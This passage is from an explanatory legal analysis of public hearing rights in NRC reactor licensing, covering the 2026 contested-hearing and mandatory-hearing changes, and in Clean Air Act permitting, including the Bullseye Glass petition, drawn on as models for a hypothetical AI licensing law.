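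In the first of two cases called *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, decided in 1984, the NRC had gone beyond judging individual contentions and excluded a whole subject from licensing hearings. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, it required reactor operators to rehearse their emergency plans with state and local authorities before running at full power. Rehearsals work best shortly before a plant opens, when the staff and equipment are in place, so a hearing on the results could delay a finished plant. In 1982 the NRC therefore adopted a rule that removed the results from the licensing hearing, though it still required a satisfactory rehearsal for a full-power license.

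The D.C. Circuit found that combination unlawful. When someone entitled to a hearing requests one, it must cover any issue they raise that is material to the licensing decision, and the NRC's own conduct showed that it considered the rehearsals material. The agency pointed out that anyone who learned of a serious failure could ask it to reopen the record. The court did not accept this as a substitute, because reopening carried a heavier burden and depended largely on the agency's discretion, whereas section 189(a) makes the hearing a right.

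The ruling protects petitioners when an agency relies on evidence they cannot contest. It helps them less when the agency changes what it relies on, because the court left the NRC wide discretion to decide which matters bear on a license. If a regulation no longer made rehearsals a condition of the license, the hearing would not have to cover them. For an AI law, the equivalent risk is that the Secretary defines "acceptable risk" so narrowly that the researcher's test results become irrelevant.

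The Union of Concerned Scientists lost in 1990 when it challenged a 1989 NRC rule that raised the threshold for contentions. The rule required a contention to include supporting facts or expert opinion and to show a genuine dispute with the application. The organization objected that much of the useful evidence comes out only later, when NRC staff publish their safety evaluation and environmental study. A contention based on those documents would be late, and boards at the time weighed late contentions on five factors, including the delay they would cause. A board could therefore reject a material issue even if the person raising it could not have done so sooner.

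The D.C. Circuit upheld the rules. It reasoned that Section 189(a) does not describe how a hearing must run, so the NRC could ask petitioners to show that there was an issue to hear. The court distinguished the 1984 case because the earlier rule had stopped everyone from ever raising a material issue, whereas the new rules still gave petitioners a way to raise late contentions. It added that this was a challenge to the rules as written, and that if the NRC later used them to exclude a material issue that nobody could have raised sooner, the person excluded could sue then.

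### From admission to a court

An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, normally a lawyer and two technical experts, decides the farmer's petition. The NRC describes these judges as independent, although they work within the agency and its commissioners hear appeals of their decisions. If the board rejects every contention, the farmer can appeal to the commissioners at once, and then ask a court to review the refusal. If the board admits even one, he becomes a party and the application becomes a "contested proceeding" as federal regulations define it.

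The parties must then disclose documents relevant to the admitted contentions without waiting for a request. Until now, NRC staff also had to assemble a hearing file with the application, the correspondence about it and their own relevant documents. According to the National Law Review summary, the November rule abolishes that file and lets parties withhold nonpublic drafts and certain internal communications. In the March proposal, *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), the NRC justified cutting disclosure by saying that technology has made more information available anyway. That is true of the application but less true of internal messages. If an engineer doubted the flood level in one, the farmer would have no way to find it without disclosure.

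Most of the hearing takes place on paper. Each side files a statement of position, written testimony and a rebuttal, and suggests questions for the judges to ask witnesses. NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) says the aim is to strengthen the presiding officer's role as a "technical fact finder." The written format may suit the farmer, who has one hydrologist and perhaps no lawyer, better than cross-examination would. The company also bears the burden of proof. Once the farmer has raised a genuine dispute, the company must show that its flood analysis meets the requirement, and he does not have to prove the site unsafe.

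If the board rules against the outsider, its decision normally takes effect immediately, so the NRC can issue the permit while he appeals. He has 20 days to ask the commissioners for review, which they may decline. After the agency's final order, he has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court in Washington or in his own region.

### The November 2026 rule

The new rule sorts most contested cases into three tracks. Each hearing notice must now give a "Standard Hearing Completion Date." The day counts below come from *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter that cites the rule. The track descriptions come from the National Law Review summary.

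| Track | Typical applications | Days to request a hearing | Completion date, in days from the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New reactors that do not rely on an approved design | 60 | 262 |
| Focused | License renewals, most amendments, reactors that use a certified design | 45 | 217 |
| Expedited | Small power increases and other narrow changes | 30 | 147 to 162 |

The Standard figure matches the sum of the steps. The farmer has 60 days to petition. If the NRC has kept its existing periods, the company and the staff then have 25 days to answer, and the farmer has 7 days to reply. The board has up to 35 days to rule on the petition and 135 days to decide the case, for a total of 262 days.

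Some reports give longer periods. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) puts the three tracks at 18, 12 and six months. The first two figures match the schedules for the NRC's entire review of an application, which the agency uses to sort cases into tracks. For the contested proceedings alone, the National Law Review summary cites an NRC estimate of about 11 to 13.5 months on the Standard and Focused tracks and under six months on the Expedited track. Those estimates run past the completion dates in the table because a case can continue after its completion date. The March proposal allowed time for a second round of contentions.

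The early stages barely change for a case like the farmer's. The old model schedule, reprinted by CustomsMobile, a site that copies federal regulations, allowed 140 days from the notice to a ruling on petitions, compared with the 127 calculated above. Most of the time saved is in the evidentiary stage. Hearings generally used to start only after NRC staff had finished their review. Now they must start as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention, unless, Gayed notes, the staff cannot yet take a position or a party plans to seek an early ruling.

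The rule also moves uranium enrichment cases, where the Act requires a hearing on the record, from the NRC's most formal procedures to the streamlined ones. The NRC appears to be relying on *Citizens Awareness*, in which the First Circuit found that streamlined reactor hearings met the APA's minimum requirements for formal hearings.

The NRC changed its hearing rules mainly to meet new deadlines. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 requires a final decision on certain reactor applications within 25 months of the NRC accepting them for review. President Trump's May 2025 Executive Order 14300 sets a deadline of 18 months for any new reactor and one year for renewing a license. In its March proposal, the NRC concedes that the old hearing milestones would overrun the order's deadlines in most cases, and that hearings sometimes overran the milestones. It also expects many more applications. The NRC's chairman,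 Ho K. Nieh, said that the rule "preserves public participation while making the hearing process more efficient," as quoted in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

Industry lawyers had wanted something like this. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) argues that problems with contested hearings are often unrelated to any material safety or environmental issue.

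The NRC received 33 comment submissions and dropped several proposals that would have made things harder for petitioners. One would have made them argue the merits of their contentions before the board had admitted any. Another, which the law firm Pillsbury described as a way to reduce inefficiency, would have split standing and admissibility into separate decisions. A third would have barred non-lawyers from representing organizations, which would have been a serious expense for a small local group. Gayed thinks the NRC dropped these proposals to help the rule survive in court, which seems plausible.

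The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in 1990 that petitioners have to commit themselves before the staff's findings exist, and this is the public-interest objection that best fits the final rule. Under the new timetable, the problem also affects the hearing. The NRC's general counsel, Matt Pociask, told reporters that the hearing "will never be the long pole in the tent" and would finish no later than the staff's technical review. So the farmer may have to present his whole case on flooding before NRC staff have published their safety evaluation, which is often the best free source of technical criticism for someone with one expert. On the shorter tracks, he would also have 45 or even 30 days to find that expert.

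An early hearing does have advantages. If a board finds a flood problem before the staff have endorsed the design, it can influence the review, and changing a drawing costs the company less than changing a foundation. If the staff's evaluation later contains new information, the farmer can still file a late contention.

After the completion date, though, a contention that raises a new issue must also meet the standard for reopening a closed record, which generally requires showing a significant safety or environmental issue that would probably have changed the result. The NRC said in March that it wanted only critical issues raised that late. But in 1984 the D.C. Circuit refused to accept reopening as a substitute for a hearing on a material issue. The NRC would answer that the new rule, unlike the one the court struck down in 1984, excludes no subject in advance, and that the same court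 upheld a refusal to reopen the record on a Louisiana reactor in *Oystershell Alliance v. NRC* (1986).

Under the reasoning of the 1990 decision, a challenge to the rule as written would probably fail. A petitioner would have a stronger case if the material issue they raised first appeared in a staff document after day 262 and the board then turned them away for not meeting the higher standard. Nobody can bring that case yet, because the first proceedings under the rule are only now beginning.

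## How could the mandatory reactor hearing be changed without changing the statute?

A contested hearing happens only if an outsider requests one and meets the NRC's tests. In July 2025 the NRC gave notice that outsiders could seek to contest a small reactor that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, wanted to build at Clinch River in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to the NRC's *Tennessee Valley Authority; Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1; Notice of Hearing*, nobody petitioned.

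The NRC had to hold a hearing anyway. Under the next sentence of section 189(a), in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, the NRC "shall hold a hearing after thirty days' notice" on each application for a construction permit for a power reactor. Lawyers call this the mandatory or uncontested hearing.

The sentence does not specify when in the review the hearing must take place, what it must examine, who must preside or how it must affect the decision. For decades the NRC settled these points through its own regulations and practices. In 2026 it changed all four, and Congress did not need to amend the statute.

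### Why Congress required a hearing nobody had asked for

Congress added the mandatory hearing in 1957, when the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. The NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) traces the amendment to concern in Congress that an agency with both jobs was licensing reactors without enough transparency. Commercial nuclear power was also new and unproven. A hearing on every application would make the agency explain itself in public even where no neighbor had the money or knowledge to object. Another aim, found in a congressional staff study from the same year, was to let the public give views early without the burdens of a contested hearing. The NRC now emphasizes this aim.

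The 1957 hearing requirement covered reactor licenses generally. In 1962 Congress limited it to construction permits, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Since then, the NRC can issue an operating license after 30 days' published notice if it has held a hearing on the construction permit and no affected person requests another. The only guaranteed hearing comes before the plant is built. TVA will need an operating license before it loads fuel at Clinch River, but the NRC will not have to hold a hearing on that license unless an affected person requests one.

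The NRC also applies the requirement to early site permits, which approve a location in advance, and to combined licenses, which authorize construction and operation together.

### A check on the staff's work

The mandatory hearing used to take place after the agency's staff had finished reviewing the application. Its purpose was to confirm that the review was sufficient. The applicant and the staff presented evidence, and the presiding officials questioned them. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing*, licensing boards held detailed hearings in the early years, and many lasted years, partly because applicants made large changes to their plans along the way.

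In 1971, the D.C. Circuit held in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* that the agency could not leave environmental issues out of mandatory hearings, which already covered safety. NEPA was then new, and the Commission's rules let a licensing board ignore environmental issues unless someone raised them.

In response, the Commission amended its regulations in 1972 to require a list of environmental findings in every mandatory hearing on a reactor, even when nobody opposed the reactor. The presiding officer, who was not part of the review team, had to decide whether the agency had complied with NEPA and whether the staff's environmental review was adequate. The officer also had to weigh the costs, benefits and reasonable alternatives independently and determine whether the permit should be issued.

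The NRC began to cut back its rules for the mandatory hearing in 2007, when it deleted the safety and environmental findings from its main hearing regulation to gain flexibility. It left similar environmental findings in two sections of its NEPA regulations, 51.105 and 51.107. In 2010 the commissioners decided to conduct the hearings on combined licenses themselves.

The hearing on TVA's earlier application for a site permit at Clinch River shows how the process worked by then. The commissioners held it on August 14, 2019, as the last step in the review, with testimony and exhibits from TVA and the staff, according to Oak Ridge Today's *NRC has public hearing on Clinch River Nuclear Site in August* (2019). In the NRC transcript, the chairman calls it an "evidentiary hearing" and welcomes members of the public in the room and on the webcast. They could watch, but the format did not allow them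 to speak.

In 2024 the NRC approved a version of the mandatory hearing based entirely on written submissions from the applicant and the staff. Morgan Lewis reports that the agency used it for the Kemmerer power reactor and the Hermes 2 test reactor. The public could still read the documents, but by then the hearing amounted to one part of the agency reviewing another part's written work.

### The April rule

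The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a final rule published on April 15 and effective May 15, deleted the remaining environmental findings from the agency's regulations for these hearings. The NRC argued that *Calvert Cliffs* had required it to treat safety and the environment equally, so it had to make environmental findings at a hearing only if it also made safety findings there. Its regulations had listed no safety findings for these hearings since 2007, so it concluded that it no longer had to make environmental ones.

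This is a plausible reading of the case, but it depends on the agency having already removed the safety findings. *Calvert Cliffs* forced the agency to add environmental questions to a hearing about safety. With the safety findings gone, the NRC could cite the same decision as a reason to remove the environmental ones.

The rule also separated the hearing from the decision. The old regulations let the Commission issue an early site permit or a combined license after a hearing if it made certain findings. The NRC kept the findings but removed the reference to a hearing, to "fully sever the historical but unnecessary link" between the two. It also made clear that its rules for adjudications do not govern mandatory reactor hearings. The Commission must still find that a proposed reactor meets the legal requirements before it issues a permit, but it can base that finding entirely on the staff's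 review.

The NRC did not ask for comments first. It relied on the APA's exemption for procedural rules. The scope of that exemption is uncertain, and a critic could argue that a duty to judge the environmental review independently is more than procedural.

### The June policy statement

With those regulations gone, the NRC could turn the hearing into a public meeting. Its policy statement took effect on June 8, 2026, and covered both new applications and those already under review.

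The staff are now to hold the hearing about 30 days after docketing an application (formally accepting it for review), which is about as early as the Act's 30-day notice requirement allows. The commissioners delegated the hearing to the agency's senior staff official, who may delegate it to an office director. A facilitator from the NRC staff runs the session, and at least one senior manager must attend. The NRC describes the format as one that local governments often use. It instructs staff to choose a place near the site, usually not on the applicant's premises, and to consider parking and public transportation.

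Presentations by the staff and the applicant should take no more than an hour. Members of the public then have up to three hours to comment or ask questions, for at most five minutes at a time. If everyone used the full five minutes, 36 people could speak. The staff transcribe the session and accept written comments for two more weeks.

The farmer could attend and raise the missing 2024 flood without a lawyer, a hydrologist or an admissible contention. The commissioners expect the staff to take comments into account "as appropriate," but the policy does not require a written response. It does require the staff to publish any answers they have to questions they could not answer at the meeting. The farmer would therefore be more likely to get an answer by asking why the analysis leaves out the flood than by commenting that it does.

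The NRC did not seek comment on this policy either. It said it had changed its mandatory hearing procedures several times without seeking comment, and that people could take part in each future hearing. The second reason is weak, because someone who speaks at a hearing about one reactor cannot change the format of the hearing.

| Question | Wording of section 189(a) | Practice before the 2024 change | Practice since June 2026 |
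|---|---|---|---|
| When? | After 30 days' notice and before the permit | After the staff's review | About 30 days after docketing |
| On what subject? | "On each application" | Whether the staff's review was sufficient | An outline of the project, and whatever the public raises |
| Before whom? | "The Commission" | A licensing board or the commissioners | A staff facilitator, with a senior manager present |
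| With what effect on the decision? | Not stated | A ruling on whether the staff's review supported the permit | The staff consider comments "as appropriate" |

The statute requires the mandatory hearing for uranium enrichment plants to be on the record, wording that the reactor provision lacks. Morgan Lewis notes that the June policy does not apply to the enrichment hearing, and in April the NRC kept uncontested enrichment cases under its adjudication rules. An AI law that said only "the Secretary shall hold a hearing on each application" would have the same gaps as the reactor provision. The Secretary could hold a meeting in the first month, before any government evaluator had tested the model, and give the researcher five minutes to describe her results.

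### Can a hearing test a review that has not happened?

The NRC's best argument is that the old hearing gave the public no role. The new one lets people speak while the staff are still deciding what to investigate, which is close to what the 1957 congressional staff study recommended. For a resident who has local knowledge but no expert to call on, this is a real improvement over watching a webcast.

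But the new hearing does not serve the old one's purpose. Thirty days after docketing, the staff have not written a safety evaluation, so nobody at the hearing can find a mistake in it. TMIA's *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing*, a short comment from the citizens' group Three Mile Island Alert, makes this objection and adds that the hearing now produces "no findings and no binding outcomes." The group is wrong, however, that people can request a contested hearing after the review is complete, because the deadline usually falls much earlier. The early deadline makes losing the old hearing more serious, since someone who first sees a problem in the staff's finished evaluation would have to file a late contention.

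The NRC argues that a second formal check is unnecessary because its staff now have decades of experience and consult the commissioners and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a body of outside experts, on significant new issues. The strength of this argument depends on the condition of the staff and the committee. At a House hearing in June 2026, Representative Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, said the NRC had lost nearly 500 professional staff since President Trump took office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Latta-Backed Bills Would Speed Nuclear Reactor Construction* (2026). In November the House passed a bill to change the committee's role. A supporter quoted in EIN Presswire's *Energy Subcommittee Advances Six Bills to Support Safe and Reliable Nuclear Power* said the bill would focus the committee on novel, safety-significant design issues it had not already considered.

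The agency also argues that the reasons for the 1957 amendment have disappeared. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave its promotional work to a different agency. The industry now has 94 operating reactors, and the public can read applications and safety evaluations online. Three Mile Island Alert calls the claim about promotional work "fiction" because it thinks the NRC plainly promotes nuclear power. That is an overstatement, since the NRC does not run a program to develop reactors as its predecessor did. Still, in its press release announcing the June policy, the NRC listed "enabling the deployment of nuclear power for the benefit of society" as part of its purpose. The industry's maturity matters less for a new kind of reactor than for another copy of an old one.

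The first hearing under the new policy took place at Clinch River on August 13, 2026, nearly seven years after the commissioners' hearing on the same site. It came late in the review, although Jeremy Bowen, who directs the NRC's advanced reactor office, said in an NRC press release that the agency was "bringing people into the licensing process earlier." The staff had already published their safety evaluation and final environmental statement, and Nuclear News' *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* (2026) had reported on July 1 that the staff recommended issuing the permit. TVA's application had been under review for a year when the policy changed, so an early hearing was no longer possible.

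As a result, people in Oak Ridge could question a finished review, which people at later hearings will not be able to do. But no independent official was there to rule on what they said. The written comment period closed on August 27, and the NRC announced the permit on September 29, four months ahead of schedule, according to *NRC Approves Construction of Nation's First Small Modular Reactor* (2026). The agency held another of these hearings on September 22 in Port Lavaca, Texas, for the four-reactor Long Mott plant. The NRC's *Mandatory Hearing for Long Mott Energy, LLC's Construction Permit Application* (2026) lists the event as a "Comment-Gathering Meeting."

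The early hearing may also become more important than the NRC first suggested. The National Law Review reports that in July the agency proposed to stop publishing draft environmental statements for comment.

### Could anyone challenge the change in court?

Nobody appears to have sued over either the April rule or the June policy, though a challenger would have some respectable arguments. The NRC claims broad discretion because the Act does not define "hearing," but since *Loper Bright*, courts do not defer to an agency merely because a statute is silent. The NRC's past practice may also count against it, because for decades it treated the mandatory hearing as a review of evidence. The NRC would reply that doing so was always a policy choice, as it said in a 2005 decision.

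The rest of section 189(a) further supports the challenger. In 1992 Congress added a separate hearing, available on request shortly before a plant with a combined license starts up, and instructed the NRC to choose formal or informal procedures for it "in its discretion." The sentence on mandatory hearings has no such language. Congress also let the NRC skip an unrequested hearing on the operating license because the agency had already held one on the construction permit, which makes more sense if the first hearing examined something.

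Another argument rests on NEPA, which requires an agency's environmental statement to accompany a proposal through the agency's existing review process. The statement cannot do so at a hearing held before the staff have written it. The NRC would answer that the safety evaluation would not exist yet either, so safety and environmental issues would still receive equal treatment.

It is harder to say who could make these arguments in court. The usual 60 days for challenging a rule directly have passed, so a new case would probably have to challenge a particular permit. Under *NRC v. Texas*, only a party to the licensing proceeding can do that, and speaking at a public meeting does not make anyone a party. Opponents who are not parties need the mandatory hearing most, but they cannot sue to enforce it. No one intervened at Clinch River. An opponent who had obtained a contested hearing could sue,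 but the NRC would say that hearing gave them everything the mandatory one would have and more.

Congress may soon abolish the mandatory hearing. Keith (2026) reports in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures* that the House passed H.R. 5549 by voice vote on November 11. Under the bill, the NRC would have to hold a hearing on these applications only if an affected person requested one. Senators Tim Scott, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, sponsor a companion bill, according to PC Patriot's *Griffith, Schrier, Veasey Introduce Nuclear Licensing Reform Bill* (2025).

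Supporters have mostly argued against the old format. In June, Jeremy Harrell, head of the conservative energy group ClearPath, told a House subcommittee that mandatory hearings had cost developers more than $500,000 in fees and delayed them by an average of six months. An evening meeting in the first weeks of a review should cost far less and cause no delay. At the same hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Bob Latta, objected to an outdated requirement for a "final public hearing," according to EIN Presswire's *Chairman Latta Delivers Opening Statement at Subcommittee on Energy Hearing*. The day before, the NRC had moved that hearing to the start of the process.

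The stronger argument for repeal is that the public already has other opportunities to be heard. Representative Troy Balderson counted more than 20 such opportunities in the licensing of a new reactor. But the NRC offers many of them by choice and could withdraw them, as it withdrew the sufficiency review. As introduced, the bill would also end the mandatory hearing for enrichment plants, the one hearing the NRC could not turn into a public meeting by policy statement.

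## What must happen before a Clean Air Act permit is issued?

For large new sources of air pollution, the Clean Air Act addresses both when the hearing takes place and what it covers, while section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act fixes neither for the mandatory reactor hearing.

Under the Clean Air Act, a company that builds and runs such a source generally needs a preconstruction permit before it builds and an operating permit under Title V, which Congress added in 1990. The operating permit gathers a plant's air pollution requirements into one document. State and local agencies issue most permits of both kinds, usually under programs that EPA has approved. Congress made a public hearing a condition of building the plant, and it made public participation a condition of approving a state's operating permit program.

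### A hearing before construction

Section 165(a) covers "major emitting facilities," roughly those that could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* prohibits constructing one unless, among other conditions, "a public hearing has been held" at which interested persons can speak or submit written views. They may address the plant's effect on air quality, "alternatives thereto, control technology requirements, and other appropriate considerations."

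A neighbor of the proposed plant can therefore join the proceeding more easily than the farmer in the reactor example, since she does not need an admissible contention. She can argue that the company should build a smaller plant, and the agency cannot exclude the subject, because the statute lists alternatives as a subject for comment.

The neighbor also gets an analysis to criticize. Section 165(e) requires an analysis of the air around the site, normally based on a year of monitoring. The results must be available at the hearing, so a state agency cannot hold the hearing until the analysis is finished. However, the company may do the analysis itself, so the neighbor may see only the applicant's numbers, without the agency's opinion of them.

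The clause does not require the agency to answer a person who comments. EPA also reads it as requiring the agency to offer a hearing, not to hold one for every permit. The Supreme Court accepted a similar approach to water permits in *Costle v. Pacific Legal Foundation*, but that statute required only an "opportunity for public hearing." The Clean Air Act's words "has been held" are harder to read that way, and a court interpreting them afresh after *Loper Bright* might require more. This would rarely matter to someone who wants to speak, since she can ask for a hearing.

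Section 165 applies only where the air already meets federal standards. In areas that fail a standard, major new plants need a different construction permit, and the public's right to comment on it comes from EPA's regulations. People who already breathe worse air therefore have a less secure right to comment.

A pending change could also weaken the hearing without amending section 165. In May 2026, EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* proposed a new definition of when construction starts. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *EPA Continues Push to Streamline Clean Air Act Major Source Permitting Process* explains that companies could build the parts of a plant that emit nothing before they have a permit, but warns that the agency might still refuse the permit. Even so, officials would probably find it harder to consider an alternative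 seriously once the company had built part of the plant.

### A comment period that exists only by regulation

For smaller, or "minor," sources, the Act requires states to regulate construction "as necessary to assure" that the air meets federal standards, but it does not mention hearings or comments. The public's right to comment on these projects comes from a regulation that EPA adopted in 1973, which requires state agencies to publish their analysis of a new source, large or small, and generally to take comments for 30 days.

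*Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements*, which EPA proposed in July 2026, would drop that requirement for minor sources and let each state decide whether to take comments, when and for how long. A state's existing rules would stay in force until the state changed them and EPA approved the change. The public could comment on that change.

EPA's best argument rests on section 165(a)(2). Congress expressly required a hearing for major sources in clean-air areas but nothing similar for minor ones, which suggests that it left the requirement out deliberately. EPA's position is weaker because, as it acknowledges, it once read the "as necessary" standard to require public participation, and that earlier reading may still carry weight under *Loper Bright*. EPA replies that Congress separated major from minor sources only in 1977, so the 1973 regulation never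 reflected a judgment about minor sources in particular.

The proposal matters most for "synthetic minor" sources, which are plants that could emit enough to count as major but accept an enforceable cap that keeps them below the threshold. Such a plant should escape section 165 only if the cap works, and a state could decide that after hearing only from the company. An AI law would have the same weakness if a developer could avoid licensing by promising to limit what its model can do. The researcher in the AI example would want to comment on that promise.

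EPA left the hearing for major sources alone, since section 165(a)(2) requires it.

### Operating permits and approved state programs

Title V is less direct. Section 502(b)(6) instructs EPA to write minimum rules for state permit programs, and the rules must provide for "public comment and a hearing." A state's program must meet those rules to get EPA's approval. If a state has no approved program, EPA must create a federal one for it, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *AZ Pub Svc Co v. EPA*.

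EPA used this power when Virginia let only people with a financial stake in a permit challenge it in court. EPA refused to approve the state's program, and the federal appeals court for that region upheld the refusal in *Virginia v. Browner* (1996).

Virginia's restriction conflicted with another part of section 502(b)(6), which requires that anyone who took part in the public comment process be able to challenge the final permit in state court. Under *NRC v. Texas*, commenting on a nuclear license does not give the commenter a similar right. If a federal AI law borrowed the Title V wording, the researcher's comments would meet the statute's test for going to court, but she would still have to show a concrete injury.

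Section 502(b)(6) does not make a hearing a condition of each permit, so a state with excellent written procedures could still fail to announce one plant's draft permit. EPA addressed most of this problem in its Title V regulations, 40 CFR Part 70, which let an agency issue most permits only if it has followed the public participation rules. In *Sierra Club v. Johnson* (2006), the Eleventh Circuit held that EPA had to object to a Georgia permit because the state had not kept the mailing list that Part 70 requires for notices. For most operating permits, a company can lose its permit if the state seriously fails to give notice, but that protection depends partly on a regulation that EPA could amend.

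### From the application to EPA's desk

Section 503(e) gives the public access to each permit application, along with the company's compliance plan, its monitoring reports and the permit itself. A company can file trade secrets separately, and EPA can keep them confidential under section 114(c), but that protection doesn't cover emission data or the contents of the permit. A glassmaker might keep a recipe secret, for example, but not the amount of chromium it emits or the limit in its permit.

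An AI law could similarly let the developer keep its training methods confidential while keeping public the license conditions and the results of safety tests, which are the closest equivalent to emission data.

After reviewing the application, the state agency prepares a draft permit with a statement of its legal and factual basis, then publishes a notice. *Guidance on Streamlining Title V Operating Permit Reviews* (2026), by Aaron Szabo, the head of EPA's air office, states that the public has at least 30 days to comment on most types of permit. Some permit modifications follow shorter procedures. Anyone can also request a public hearing, according to EPA's *Participate in the Permitting Process*.

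The agency must then answer every significant comment in writing. EPA made this duty explicit only in 2020, in *Revisions to the Petition Provisions of the Title V Permitting Program*. Congress had already given neighboring states a similar right in 1990. Section 505(a) of the Act requires a permitting agency to notify states within 50 miles of the source and bordering states whose air the source may affect. If the agency rejects a state's recommendation, it must explain why in writing. The Act does not give members of the public the same right, so their right to an answer depends on EPA's regulation.

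Next, the state sends EPA the proposed permit, the statement of its basis and any responses to comments. EPA has 45 days to object. If it does not, section 505(b)(2) gives "any person" another 60 days to petition it to object. The petitioner does not have to live near the plant or prove an injury. Congress allowed EPA to waive both its own review and the right to petition for categories of smaller sources, but not for major ones.

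In a May 2026 memo, Szabo encourages states to shorten this sequence. If a state expects no significant comments, it can send the draft to EPA on the day it opens the comment period, so that both reviews run at the same time. The last day to petition would then fall about 105 days after the notice. If a significant comment arrives, the state must respond and resubmit the permit, and EPA's 45-day review starts again. But the state first decides whether a comment is significant. If it decides that one isn't, the commenter could lose both the written response and the extra time, though she could still petition.

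The memo also reminds EPA's regional offices that they can finish a permit review early or skip it, and that not objecting to a permit does not mean EPA approves of it. In 2020 EPA justified the petition process partly by saying that it may miss violations because permits are complex and its own review is brief. If its staff now read fewer permits, EPA will depend more on outsiders to find violations. Under the memo, finishing early does not move up the outsiders' deadline, because their 60 days to petition always start after the full 45-day review period.

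### The Bullseye Glass permit

Bullseye Glass makes colored art glass in Portland, Oregon. It needed a Title V permit because the state's environmental agency decided that a federal standard for toxic emissions from glassmaking applied to its factory. The company applied in May 2017. EPA's 2020 *Order Responding to Petition on Title V Operating Permit* describes what happened once the draft permit was ready.

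| Date | Event | How it fits the rules |
|---|---|---|
| November 15, 2019 | Oregon publishes notice of the draft permit | Comment period opens |
| December 17, 2019 | Oregon holds a public hearing | Part 70 requires an opportunity for one |
| January 10, 2020 | Comment period closes | 56 days after the notice; the minimum is 30 |
| February 14, 2020 | Oregon sends EPA the proposed permit and its responses to comments | EPA's 45 days start the next day |
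| March 30, 2020 | EPA's review period ends without an objection | The 60 days for petitions start the next day |
| April 14, 2020 | Oregon issues the final permit | It need not wait for petitions |
| May 29, 2020 | Last day to petition | Day 60 |
| June 1, 2020 | Daniel Forbes petitions EPA | Three days late, by EPA's count |
| August 18, 2020 | EPA denies the petition | 78 days later; the Act allows 60 |

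The permit became final 45 days before the deadline for petitions. Under section 505(b)(2), a petition does not suspend a permit that the state has already issued, so Bullseye could operate under its permit while EPA considered the petition.

Forbes, who had written a news article about the factory in 2016, filed his petition on June 1, apparently because Oregon's report gave that date as the deadline. EPA replied that petitioners are responsible for checking the dates. It answered the petition anyway but reserved the right to argue that he had filed too late.

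It seems unfair to hold a citizen to a deadline that the state miscounted. Szabo concedes that regional offices and states have calculated these dates inconsistently, and his memo sets one method for everyone. EPA's *Title V Petitions*, a guide for the public last updated in October 2025, says the agency will list every deadline on a central website and that people should check with the regional office until then. An AI law could avoid the problem by requiring the Secretary to publish the deadline and making the published date binding.

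### What a petition has to prove

The federal standard required Bullseye to test its chromium emissions while making the type of glass most likely to release the metal. Forbes complained that the company had used the wrong recipe in its 2017 test, because it regularly sold another glass containing ten times as much chromium.

EPA rejected the petition partly because nobody had made this point during the comment period. Section 505(b)(2) limits petitions to objections raised with "reasonable specificity" in the comments, unless it was impracticable to raise them then or the grounds arose later. Forbes thought he had raised his objection both at the hearing and in writing. EPA found in the record that commenters had questioned whether the factory's filters could control chromium and had asked for regular testing, but none had claimed that the company tested the wrong glass. His 2016 article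 did not count either, because the state had to have a chance to respond to the objection in the permit proceeding.

The rule makes some sense, since a state should be able to correct a mistake before someone takes it to the federal government. But it is hard on people without lawyers. The commenters named the right pollutant and questioned the testing, but their comments were still not specific enough.

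EPA's other reason was that Forbes had accused the company of breaking the rules but had not identified a flaw in the permit. That accusation belongs in an enforcement case, which EPA, the state or a private citizen can bring. He might have done better to argue that the permit's testing terms were too weak to show whether the factory complied.

Under the 2020 rule, a petitioner must identify a legal requirement and explain why the permit, or the process behind it, does not meet it, citing a specific permit term where one applies. She must also show where the comments raised the issue, identify the state's response and explain why it is inadequate. These requirements are about as demanding as those for an NRC contention, but the petitioner, unlike someone filing a contention, normally writes after seeing the state's response.

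If the petitioner "demonstrates" that the permit violates the Act, EPA must object. Federal appeals courts agree that EPA has no choice, but they let EPA judge whether the petitioner has demonstrated a violation. Some also deferred to EPA's interpretation of "demonstrates." Courts can no longer do that after *Loper Bright*, but they will probably still be reluctant to second-guess EPA's view of the technical evidence.

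If EPA objects after the state has issued the permit, the Act requires EPA to modify, terminate or revoke it. The state then has 90 days to submit a corrected permit, or EPA takes over the decision. If EPA denies the petition, the petitioner can ask a federal appeals court to review the denial.

### Can a petition reopen an earlier permit?

Suppose a state decided years ago that a plant's expansion was minor, so the company never had to meet the stricter requirements for major construction. A neighbor now petitions against the plant's operating permit because it omits those requirements. EPA's position in 2017 was that Title V permitting collects existing requirements and does not reopen the state's earlier decision.

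Two appeals courts reached opposite results on this in 2020. *Sierra Club v. EPA* concerned changes made at a Utah coal plant in the 1990s. The Tenth Circuit held that EPA could not refuse to consider whether the rules for major construction applied, because EPA's own regulations plainly include those rules among the requirements for an operating permit. In *Environmental Integrity Project v. EPA*, which concerned an ExxonMobil chemical plant in Texas, the Fifth Circuit accepted EPA's position.

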